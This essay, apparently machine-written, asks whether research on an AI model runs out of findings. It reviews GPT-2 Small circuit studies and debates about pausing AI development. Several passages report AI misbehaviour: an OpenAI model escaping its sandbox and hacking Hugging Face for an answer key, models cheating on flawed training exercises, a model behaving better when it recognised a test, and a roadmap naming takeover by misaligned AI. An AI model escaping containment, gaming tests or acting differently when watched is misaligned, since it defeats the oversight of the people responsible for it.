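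Findings also differ in value, and changing what is counted can reverse the result. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted American companies' patents instead of inferring ideas from growth, and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input is rising. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of that paper, reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled since 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Over the same period, the stock market value of the average patent fell. Companies may therefore have as many good ideas as ever but profit less from them.

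Researchers could make the same distinction when counting findings about an AI model. Raters who didn't know when each finding appeared could score it separately for how much it explains and how useful it is. If only the usefulness scores had fallen over time, that would suggest that the model had become less relevant, not that there was little left to learn about it.

Crowding also lowers the yield, because people working on the same problem duplicate one another's work. Erdil and colleagues represent this by making output proportional to effort raised to a power, λ, and cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people make only twice as many findings. When three quarters of the researchers leave in World B, the yield of those who remain should therefore double to 0.8. It stays at 0.4, so half of the opportunities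 must have gone. Restoring effort to 100 researcher-years would produce 20 findings rather than 40.

Very small groups may have the opposite problem. If almost everyone leaves, nobody maintains the shared software or catches mistakes, and the few who remain may find less than before. The yield then falls because people left, and would recover if they came back.

### Who leaves, and why

Multiplying effort by yield doesn't show what caused what. In the mixed world, lower effort accounts for half of the fall in findings. But if fifty people left because they were finding less, depletion ultimately caused the whole fall.

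The timing of departures could help to distinguish exhausted knowledge from abandoned attention. AI companies choose release dates for reasons that have little to do with how much is left to learn about another company's two-year-old open-weight model. If researchers leave that model soon after a release, while they are still producing findings at a steady rate, the new model probably drew them away. If they leave gradually after a couple of years with few findings, they were probably running out of things to learn from the old one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers who expect a decline may use the next release as an occasion to leave before it starts.

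Departures also change the average ability of those who remain. *Time and spatial trends in landing per unit of effort*, a study of a coastal fishery, mentions that less skilled fishermen may give up when fish become scarce, which keeps the average catch high. In research, the most able researchers may leave first because they have the best offers. Suppose that, of the 100 researchers in the first year, 20 each make one finding a year and the other 80 each make one every four years. The average is then 0.4 findings a year. Even without depletion, it would fall to 0.25 if the 20 left and rise to 1 if the 80 left. Comparing each researcher's yield with their own in earlier years would remove most of this effect.

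### What separate teams find

When two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many remain to be found. Suppose each team makes 20 findings. If they have 16 in common, each has made 80% of the other's findings, which suggests that there are about 25 in total (20 × 20 ÷ 16). Together the teams have made 24 of them. If they have only two in common, the estimated total is 200, and they have made 38.

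Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied a related method from ecology to fuzzing. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, treated each kind of program behaviour as a species, and found that such estimates were reasonably accurate. But they also depend on the tool, because they cover only what that fuzzer could ever find.

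Applying these methods directly to published papers would be a mistake. Researchers read one another's work and have little reason to publish a finding that someone else has already made, so the literature would show far too little overlap. Security researchers face a similar problem. RAND, an American think tank, estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret software flaws within a year and 40% within 14 years, CyberScoop reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a presentation of the RAND research (Ablon, 2017), defines the rate as the percentage that others discover and disclose, so the estimate leaves out flaws that others found and kept to themselves.

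Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same. Two groups studying different things both came across head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Their results overlap if a finding is defined by the component it concerns, but may not if it is defined by what the component does.

Even in a well-run comparison, a large overlap between the two teams' findings is weaker evidence than a small one. Both teams are likely to make the easy findings, so a large overlap may show only that those have been made. A small overlap is good evidence that much remains to be found, as long as the teams were looking for the same kinds of thing in the same parts of the model.

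### How much is still unexplained

If researchers could already explain nearly everything a model does, there would be little left to discover, but "everything" is hard to define. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, stresses that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples. Researchers might explain 90% of how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name in sentences about Mary and John, but almost nothing about how it continues a recipe.

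Barez and colleagues add that researchers often can't tell whether a mechanism they have identified produces a behaviour on its own or together with others. They also warn that confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it to control the behaviour. How much of a model counts as explained therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe, predict or change it.

A large unexplained share means there is more to find, but current tools may not be able to find it. In that case, knowledge of the model would still be exhausted for now, by the definition used here. To support the claim that attention was abandoned, researchers would have to go back to the model and explain some of the remainder with existing methods.

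### Paying people to stay

The most direct test would be for a funder to find 40 researchers who are about to leave a model but are willing to stay another year, then choose 20 by lottery and pay them to stay. The lottery would prevent the most able researchers from sorting themselves into the group that leaves, and the paid group would have to stay even if they were finding less. The other 20 would move to a newer model as planned, and comparing the two groups' results would show how much the paid group gave up by staying.

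With the yields in the earlier example, the 20 who stayed would make about eight findings in world B but only one or two in world A, a difference large enough to notice. Five people would make about two in world B and less than one in world A, and chance could easily reverse that order.

The funder could also limit half of the group to the tools that existed when most researchers left the model, and let the other half use any tools. If both halves did well, lack of attention was the main problem. If only the half with new tools did well, the earlier researchers had probably found most of what they could with the old tools, and the new ones had made more findings possible. If neither did well, the model would look exhausted for now, although a year might be too short for the hardest findings.

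The people in the experiment might work less hard on a model they had wanted to leave, which would make it seem more exhausted than it is. The funder would also have to disregard whether a conference accepted the findings, since reviewers might prefer results about newer models. It would be cheaper to study researchers who returned to an older model for their own reasons. But they probably chose models in which they expected to find something, so their results may exaggerate how much is left to find in other models.

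## What researchers found when they went back

Short of a paid experiment, the best evidence comes from researchers who returned to an older model for their own reasons. GPT-2 Small has an unusually long record of such work. Much of it is about indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads in their circuit into seven classes. Together, the heads find the name that appears twice, exclude it and copy the other name.

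| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Sends much the same signal, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the end of the text and steers the name movers away from "John", the subject |
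| Name mover | Looks back at "Mary" and raises that name's score |
| Negative name mover | Looks back at "Mary" and lowers that name's score |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if someone disables the name movers |

They found the circuit by working backwards from the answer. At each step, they took a head's output from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, sent it along one route through the network, and checked how much less the model favoured "Mary". They measured this preference as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

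To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The circuit alone kept 87% of the score difference, a measure they called faithfulness. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether performance changed equally in both. It did when they removed a random selection of heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the selection that would produce the largest gap, they found one where the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference. The model therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

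The circuit did predict a weakness. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With such a sentence added, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

Wang and colleagues listed several gaps. They hadn't worked out what the layers between the attention layers contribute. They knew that some signal about the position of the first "John" reached the name movers, but not what it consisted of. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads "due to time constraints". Nothing they wrote suggests that they were running out of things to find.

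### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that stand in

Two results puzzled the researchers. Two heads made the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from making confident mistakes. Also, when the researchers disabled all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They guessed that the model had learned to do this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

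*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of the opposing heads, head 7 in layer 10, which discourages repetition in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, it also lowers the score of "Mary", although repeating the name is correct there.

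This also explained part of the backup effect. Once the name movers are gone, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly enough to trigger the opposing heads, so they stop pulling its score down. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to this. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the full explanation. They devised some new ways to infer a head's function from its weights, but otherwise relied on familiar techniques and a lot of work on one head.

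Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation was specific to one task. They disabled individual heads in models from several families while the models read ordinary text, and later components compensated in all of them. The amount varied enormously from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a routine step that rescales the model's activity, which amplifies whatever remains when a head is disabled. They thought a single clear explanation was unlikely.

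Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that disabling a component tests only one setting. The test therefore can't distinguish a backup that switches on only when another component fails from a component that always opposes the other's signal in proportion to its strength. They reduced the signal by degrees instead, and then reversed it. The response was close to a straight line, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses in between fairly well. On this view, the backups had been opposing the signal all along, and stopped when its source was disabled.

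They ran most of their experiments on a true-or-false task in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where 68 of 81 components responded reliably. Most opposed the signal, but 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 Small's circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. That is good evidence against an emergency switch, but three exceptions in ten heads is a lot for a single explanation. The experiment also rearranges an old operation, swapping activity between two prompts, so someone could probably have run it in 2022.

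### How much of the task the circuit explains

The 87% figure has held up less well than the description of the heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two disabled the rest of the network in the same way. They tried different methods on this circuit. When they disabled individual connections between heads instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. Other choices gave much lower scores.

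The score also varied from one sentence to another, even with the procedure fixed. Scores for the middle half of the sentences could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues don't think there is one correct procedure. Replacing activity with zeros tests whether the circuit includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while researchers who replace it with averages take that for granted. Miller and colleagues wrote much faster software for such tests, but anyone could have found the problem without it by trying a second procedure.

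*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific gap by looking at the model's mistakes. The 2022 circuit's answer matched the model's 99.5% of the time when the model chose the right name, but only 15% of the time when it chose the wrong one. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit usually got those sentences right, which made it better at the task than the model it was supposed to explain.

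Zhang and colleagues then searched the omitted heads for ones that would restore the mistakes. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The model got 225 of these wrong. The original circuit reproduced about 32 of the mistakes and the enlarged one about 169, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did biasing the circuit towards the subject's name.

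Fewer than 1% of the sentences are involved, and the model was probably undecided about many of them, but the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. A circuit used to diagnose failures needs to fail on the same inputs as the model.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) made an even simpler discovery in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 sentences in which one person gives one of eight objects to another. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" but on only 19 of the other 255. The objects came from the 2022 study's lists, and researchers had treated them as interchangeable. Running the model took about ten minutes on a laptop, so anyone could have found this four years earlier by sorting the results by object.

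Their scoring was stricter than in 2022 because the right name had to be the next word the model wrote. When the model failed, it may often have written some other word rather than the wrong name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) disagrees more with the 2022 result, and the gap is harder to explain. It reports that GPT-2 Small can't do the task at all, and prefers the right name to the subject's only 57% of the time. The same comparison gave 99.3% in 2022, so the scoring can't account for the difference. The wording of the prompts might, but a basic fact about a famous result shouldn't be this uncertain.

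### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, GPT-2 Small represents each word as a list of 768 numbers, which encodes many more than 768 concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that learns a much larger set of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list by adding up a few of them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. One popular set for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features per layer. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most.

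*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to identify the unexplained position signal. The three most important features responded to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after the word "and", so the signal wasn't the name's place in the sentence or its distance from the repeat.

They confirmed this without using the features. They replaced the induction layers' activity in the original run with activity from sentences that had different names and extra text but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of the score difference. When the replacement activity came from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. Researchers could have run this test in 2022, but they would have needed to think of "and" first. Once the tool existed,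 the idea came easily. A second group found related features at around the same time, and another researcher had independently made similar observations.

Kissane and colleagues also inspected all 144 heads, and only 14 seemed to have a single role. Head 2 in layer 10, for example, both copies digits and helps complete web addresses. A name like "name mover" therefore describes what a head does in one task, and may not cover much of what it does in others.

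Researchers have also used the known circuit to find weaknesses in sparse autoencoders, the new tool. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a second dictionary for comparison, using labels for the properties already known to matter, the two names and their order. The autoencoders also found meaningful features, but changing them gave less control over the model's answer than changing those in the labeled dictionary. The autoencoders sometimes missed a concept because a slightly stronger one overshadowed it, or split a simple yes-or-no property into many features.

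Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had similar trouble. The feature most closely associated with failure in their sentences was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five runs with different random sentences, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but this feature ranked first only once.

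### New maps of a familiar circuit

Several newer methods have mostly confirmed earlier findings. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco (2024) broke the attention heads' weights into simpler parts and traced the signals that pass between heads, which revealed redundant routes that earlier studies had missed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) classified 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads as real. One cluster of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers.

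*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) supports a more detailed claim from 2022, that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries but not their keys. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces the same chain of heads using components smaller than a head.

The inventors of these methods use the 2022 circuit to check them, and would probably have revised any method that failed to find the name movers. Some of the overlap therefore comes from this checking, which makes it weaker evidence that the main parts of the circuit have all been found than the same overlap between separate teams would be.

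Other recent work calls for a larger revision. *The price of knowing how a network computes* found that three heads can be enough to carry the answer from one sentence to another. This is consistent with the figure of 26, which also includes heads that work out the answer. But the paper also covers ten training runs of another language model that differed only in their random starting points. Some needed one head, some two and others at least three, although they were about equally accurate. It also found that estimates based on 100 prompts made false claims close to the threshold look true 38% of the time.

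*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with five other models and found that, at the smallest size tested, removing the relevant activity at the repeated name was enough to reduce GPT-2 Small's performance to roughly chance. The other models still did well unless the relevant activity was also removed at the end of the sentence.

AI systems have also begun to repeat this kind of work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 design its own experiments to reanalyse circuits from six published tasks, including this one. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component and often agreed with the human experts. Some of the disagreements exposed weak claims by the experts. Researchers had described one head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous word, but in ordinary text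 that word got the most attention only 42% of the time. Automated reanalysis could show quickly, and with little effort, whether researchers can learn more from a model. However, Haklay and colleagues found signs that the system had memorised the published answer to at least one task, a particular risk with famous circuits.

The table shows which of the main findings needed new tools.

| Work | Finding about GPT-2 Small | Possible with 2022 tools? | Effect on earlier claims |
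|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | An opposing head suppresses repeated words | Mostly | Made a guess precise |
| Miller and colleagues | The circuit's score depends on the test | Yes | Weakened the 87% figure |
| Kissane and colleagues | The position signal depends on "and" | The test, but probably not the idea | Filled a gap |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | The model fails on "the keys" | Yes | Showed that objects aren't interchangeable |
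| Zhang and colleagues | Omitted heads cause many mistakes | Mostly | Showed what the circuit lacked |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Most tested heads compensate in proportion | Probably | Disputed the idea of a backup switch |

New tools clearly helped, but most of these discoveries seem to have depended mainly on researchers asking a new question and pursuing it patiently. In 2022, there was still more to learn about GPT-2 Small, even on the task they had studied most closely.

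### Small networks that do arithmetic

A network trained only to do simple arithmetic should be much easier to study exhaustively. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) took a step in that direction with a drastically simplified version of the task about names. The best-known small networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial.

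Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explained a one-layer network that added numbers and wrapped round at 113. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives the highest score to the number whose angle matches the total. It uses several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, so that a wrong number that almost matches on one circle scores badly on another.

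*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with a slightly different design use another method. These networks take the point midway between the two numbers on the circle and work out the sum from its direction. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network is less confident. The researchers could use this to tell the methods apart. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of a more general algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only the right answer is in every set.

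A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Shuffling five cards in one fixed way and then in another gives the same result as a single third shuffle, which the network has to identify. Mathematicians call this group multiplication. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the second card to fourth place, and combine information about the sets.

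In 2024, Wu and colleagues partly reconciled the two explanations and found structure that both had missed. They tested their own explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

These revisions came mainly from examining more networks and checking explanations more strictly. The later teams usually trained their own networks, so they often corrected a general claim about networks rather than the description of the first one studied. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, agreed that some networks add angles but found that others don't. A freeze that kept everyone on the same weights would have made that discovery less likely, unless researchers could still train small networks for comparison.

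### When more work brought little

Some efforts have gone badly. In late 2023, a Google DeepMind team published *Fact Finding*, a detailed attempt to explain how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team traced the recall to a few early layers but couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers perform it. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler methods proved better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar settings. Months later, the researchers gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks.

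These researchers did change course because of disappointing results. But they were disappointed with their methods and goals, and didn't claim that a particular model had run out of things to find. *Fact Finding* describes something closer to the opposite, where a large, well-defined question remained but the available tools couldn't answer it. Under the definition used here, that part of the model was exhausted for the time being.

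### What the published cases leave out

Nearly all these examples are successes, which is partly why they were published. A team that spent six months on GPT-2 Small and found nothing would have had little to submit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did publish the failure of their explanation, but they also had a striking result about keys. The six findings in the table might have come from six attempts or sixty, a tenfold difference in yield.

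The papers also don't record how many months people spent on the work. Ten minutes on a laptop is only the computing time, and excludes planning the study, writing the code and interpreting the results. Without figures for people's time, nobody can say whether a finding in 2026 took more work than one in 2023.

Some of the findings may also be wrong, and a count of discoveries should allow for that. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reran 30 pieces of interpretability research and found at least one reproducibility problem in over 90% of them. Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing software, and AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces.

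A few sound discoveries made with old tools are enough to show that researchers had not exhausted what they could learn. How the cases were selected therefore matters less for that claim, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many discoveries another hundred researcher-years would bring. The cases are also weak evidence about abandoned models, because people never stopped studying GPT-2 Small. A model that everyone left after six months might have more easy discoveries left, but it would lack the tools and earlier results that made many of these discoveries possible.

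The cases also do not show that the discoveries were worth the effort. Few people need to know why a model from 2019 fails on sentences about keys. The results about method, such as checking whether a circuit reproduces a model's mistakes, are probably more valuable because researchers can apply them to models that people use.

### Neglected human genes

Some evidence from biology doesn't depend on success stories. In *Large-Scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) looked at human genes in general, including those that hardly anyone had studied. They collected hundreds of facts about each gene, such as its length and how active it is in different tissues, and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers had been written about it.

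The predictions were fairly accurate. Many of the best predictors were properties that had made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers had largely stayed with the genes they started on. Fewer than 10% of genes accounted for more than 90% of the papers, and about 30% had never been the focus of a study. Yet large-scale experiments had linked many of the neglected genes to disease. Young scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead their own laboratory, which gave others a good reason to avoid those genes.

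In a 2024 follow-up, Richardson, Stoeger and colleagues looked for the point at which these understudied genes drop out of research. Better tools let researchers detect the genes in experiments that cover the whole genome, but researchers still tend to leave them out when they choose which results to highlight in a paper.

The comparison supports the idea that a field can neglect valuable questions for decades. However, biologists crowded around old subjects, while AI researchers are drawn to new ones. A gene linked to disease also stays relevant as long as people have it, but a mechanism in an old model may not matter once later models work differently.

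Someone could try the same design on GPT-2 Small. Automatic maps now measure how strongly each of its 144 heads connects to the others, so a researcher could compare those measurements with the number of papers about each head. If many influential heads had no papers, that would be a sign of neglect even if no one had gone back and found something new.

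## What a development freeze would change

Researchers who return to an AI model after three years usually find that better ones have replaced it. A development freeze would prevent this for a while, because nobody could train a more capable model than the ones that existed when the freeze began. The best models would stay relevant during that time, much as a gene neglected for thirty years can still matter to patients when a biologist returns to it.

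Support for slowing AI development grew inside the leading companies in July 2026. During a test, an OpenAI model had broken out of its sandbox and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that employees of those companies asked the US government the same month to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", doesn't call for a freeze now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

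### How the incentives would shift

A freeze would affect peer review most directly. No better model could come out while a paper about the best existing one was under review. Reviewers could still ask for results on a rival company's model, but there would be no successor to test.

New models would keep appearing, though, because weaker developers could still catch up with the best existing ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios about AI, expects them to catch up under a slowdown if the leaders also publish their research. He explains why in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

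Interpretability researchers outside the companies mostly depend on open-weight models. If the best of these are still less than a year behind the closed models and keep improving at the same pace, better ones would keep coming out for most of the first year of a freeze, and outside researchers would have the same reasons to switch as they do now. Catching up with the closed models could take longer if, as Kokotajlo thinks, the Chinese developers who make many of the open-weight models rely largely on American progress. A one-year freeze might therefore end before it changed much for outside researchers.

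Once the others had caught up, researchers who wanted something new would ideally invent better methods, but it is easier to fine-tune an open-weight model for a few days and present the result as a new object of study. Some variants are useful, such as models deliberately given a hidden goal. But two hundred variants with one paper each would leave the field about as scattered as before, although findings might carry over more often between variants of one model than between unrelated models.

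A freeze would immediately give company researchers more time. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that human delays used to leave gaps between releases. Researchers could use those gaps to examine new abilities, design better tests and develop alignment techniques, but the gaps have been shrinking. A freeze would bring them back. The companies' research questions would still change somewhat, because customers would find new uses for the same models and run into new problems. Companies would also have less reason to retire a model if they had nothing better to replace it with, but they might still drop it for an equally good one that was cheaper to run.

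### Belrose's argument and the replies

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would harm safety research. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Some of the best alignment techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, also made models more useful, so Belrose doubts that alignment research could flourish while capabilities research was paused.

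In Belrose's account, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to test before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose says most of this work led nowhere and some of it left the field with misleading ideas. A pause could bring another "winter", in which plausible mistakes become accepted because nobody can test them.

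Commenters made several replies:

- Researchers in a pause would still have GPT-4, and there was no shortage of experiments to run on it. One commenter guessed that it could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work.
- Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, which may explain the slow progress better than the lack of models does.
- The early theorists left useful concepts that later guided experiments.
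- Polite behaviour doesn't show that a model is aligned, since it could behave well towards the people who control it while having other goals.

Belrose replied to the first point that research wouldn't literally go back to pure theory, but its quality would drop considerably. This is a more modest claim, and the history offers less support for it. Researchers had no capable models before 2020, whereas in a freeze they would have the best ones ever built, along with far more colleagues and better tools.

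GPT-2 came out in 2019, before the supposed winter ended, and researchers were still making discoveries about it in 2026. So at least by the end of the winter, the field was short of people and methods as well as models.

The earlier period also differs from a freeze because researchers before 2020 could reasonably put off an experiment until a better model came out. During a long freeze, waiting would achieve nothing. Researchers could also expect better models during every other quiet period in AI, including OpenAI's pause in July 2026, when other companies kept training and, according to thezvi, Altman still intended to release OpenAI's next model soon. None of these periods shows how researchers would behave if they believed no better model was coming.

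Later events support Belrose on one point. A freeze at GPT-4's level would have kept researchers from seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave better because it recognised a test, or an OpenAI model break out of a test. They might have spent years solving the wrong problems. But this argument is weaker against a freeze that starts now, because researchers would still have the models that do these things.

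One LessWrong commenter asked whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o could have produced techniques that prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The commenter didn't know, but thought that if the answer was no, there was almost no hope of aligning a superhuman system at the first attempt, with or without a pause. The question is a good way to judge what a freeze could achieve, and researchers could investigate part of it now by checking whether a method developed only on 2024 models stops a 2026 model from cheating in the same kind of test.

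### Freezing late

If better models make better research subjects, a freeze should start as late as is safe. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". The leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than their rivals would need to catch up. With a two-year lead, they could spend almost two years on safety and still be ahead. But they might not know how long their lead was or how close AI was to becoming dangerous.

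In 2023, within months of GPT-4's release, Alexander also asked a handful of alignment researchers whether they needed better models, and they said they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. This suggests that researchers wouldn't run out of work early in a freeze, but it isn't evidence about the fifth year. Alexander wanted a broader survey, which would still be useful if it asked people what they would study in each year of a long freeze.

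A 2026 version of the argument adds a second reason for waiting to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. By default, the company would pause once its models were capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, provided they were also aligned. Pausing later would allow its models to do more safety work and give researchers more powerful systems to study.

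The plan makes an exception for a company with a large lead, which could stop sooner. It makes another for a leader whose rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods. Slowing down early would barely shrink that company's lead, because its rivals would slow down too. The plan does not guarantee safety, and it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably its most likely outcome.

In a worldwide freeze, no rival would be catching up, so there would be less need to save the pause for the best moment. Governments could freeze early, study the existing models, allow one step forward and freeze again. They would still have to weigh what researchers might learn from a stronger model against the danger of building it.

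### Slowing down instead

A 2026 LessWrong post argues for slowing development rather than freezing it, so that the progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, partly because alignment research might need more advanced systems to make headway. At that rate, an advance that took six months in 2025 would take two and a half to five years. Researchers could often finish a two-year project before a better model appeared. But they would know one was coming, so some would wait for it and reviewers might still ask for it.

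Commenters were not convinced that researchers need better models yet. One opponent of the post responded to a comparison between working on today's AI and trying to make jetliners safe when only propeller planes exist. The commenter replied that nobody has made the propeller planes safe either, because engineers rely on a collection of tricks that usually keep them in the air, and when one crashes, nobody fully understands why. Another commenter said that hardly any effort had gone into alignment theory, and that governments could end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly if theory turned out to need better models.

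Theory is an important exception to the worry about running out of discoveries, because theorists don't use up the facts about any particular model. But Belrose trusts theory less than any other kind of work, and another LessWrong commenter doubts that a freeze would produce much of it, since people have worked on these questions for decades. Both commenters could be right if few people were involved.

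### What researchers say they would do

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", listed what he would want from slower development, and thezvi reproduces the list. Thomas would want much better interpretability, stronger ways of controlling models, a science of how AI behaviour develops, detailed investigations of individual incidents, and outside auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing companies. He would also put great effort into automating alignment research.

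Kokotajlo gives more technical examples in the 80,000 Hours interview. Companies probably train their models on many flawed programming exercises, some of which are impossible to solve without cheating, so the models learn to cheat. Under less competitive pressure, the companies could find and remove more of these exercises. They could also change how they train a model, see how its character changes, and repeat this until they understood how it learns honesty. And they could keep using models that reason in readable text, even if a more efficient design hid the reasoning.

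Most of Kokotajlo's examples involve training new models rather than studying one set of weights for years. A freeze as defined here would allow such training as long as the new models were no more capable than the old ones. Each retrained version would give researchers something new to study, and comparing it with the previous version could show what the change in training did. The argument that researchers would soon run out of discoveries under a freeze leaves out this work.

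A stricter freeze might ban all large training runs, because inspectors could find it hard to tell a safety experiment from an attempt to build a more powerful model. Researchers could still investigate incidents and look for circuits, but they couldn't test most ideas about how training shapes behaviour. The choice between these two kinds of freeze could matter more for safety research than how long the freeze lasts.

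### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations for a fall in discoveries lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | First two years of a freeze | Later years | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted knowledge | Many findings, because the newest models are barely studied | Few, until someone invents new tools | Money for new tools |
| Abandoned attention | Many findings | Still many, if people stay with the same models | Agreement on a few shared models |
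| Lost relevance | Findings about the newest models keep their value | The same, until the freeze ends | Work on findings that transfer |

A freeze wouldn't restore the relevance of a finding that stopped mattering because a better model had already replaced the one studied. It also couldn't help with findings that never mattered, such as a quirk in a model nobody uses.

An invented example shows how the explanations interact. Suppose that a year's work on a model uncovers half of what is still unknown about it and within reach of current tools. A new model arrives every year, everyone moves to it, and a fixed share of what they know, *t*, carries over. If they know a share *s* of the findings at the end of each year, they start the next model knowing *ts* and then halve what remains, so

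s = 1 − (1 − ts)/2, which gives s = 1/(2 − t).

Suppose a three-year freeze begins when a new model comes out. After the freeze, a successor comes out and researchers study it for a year.

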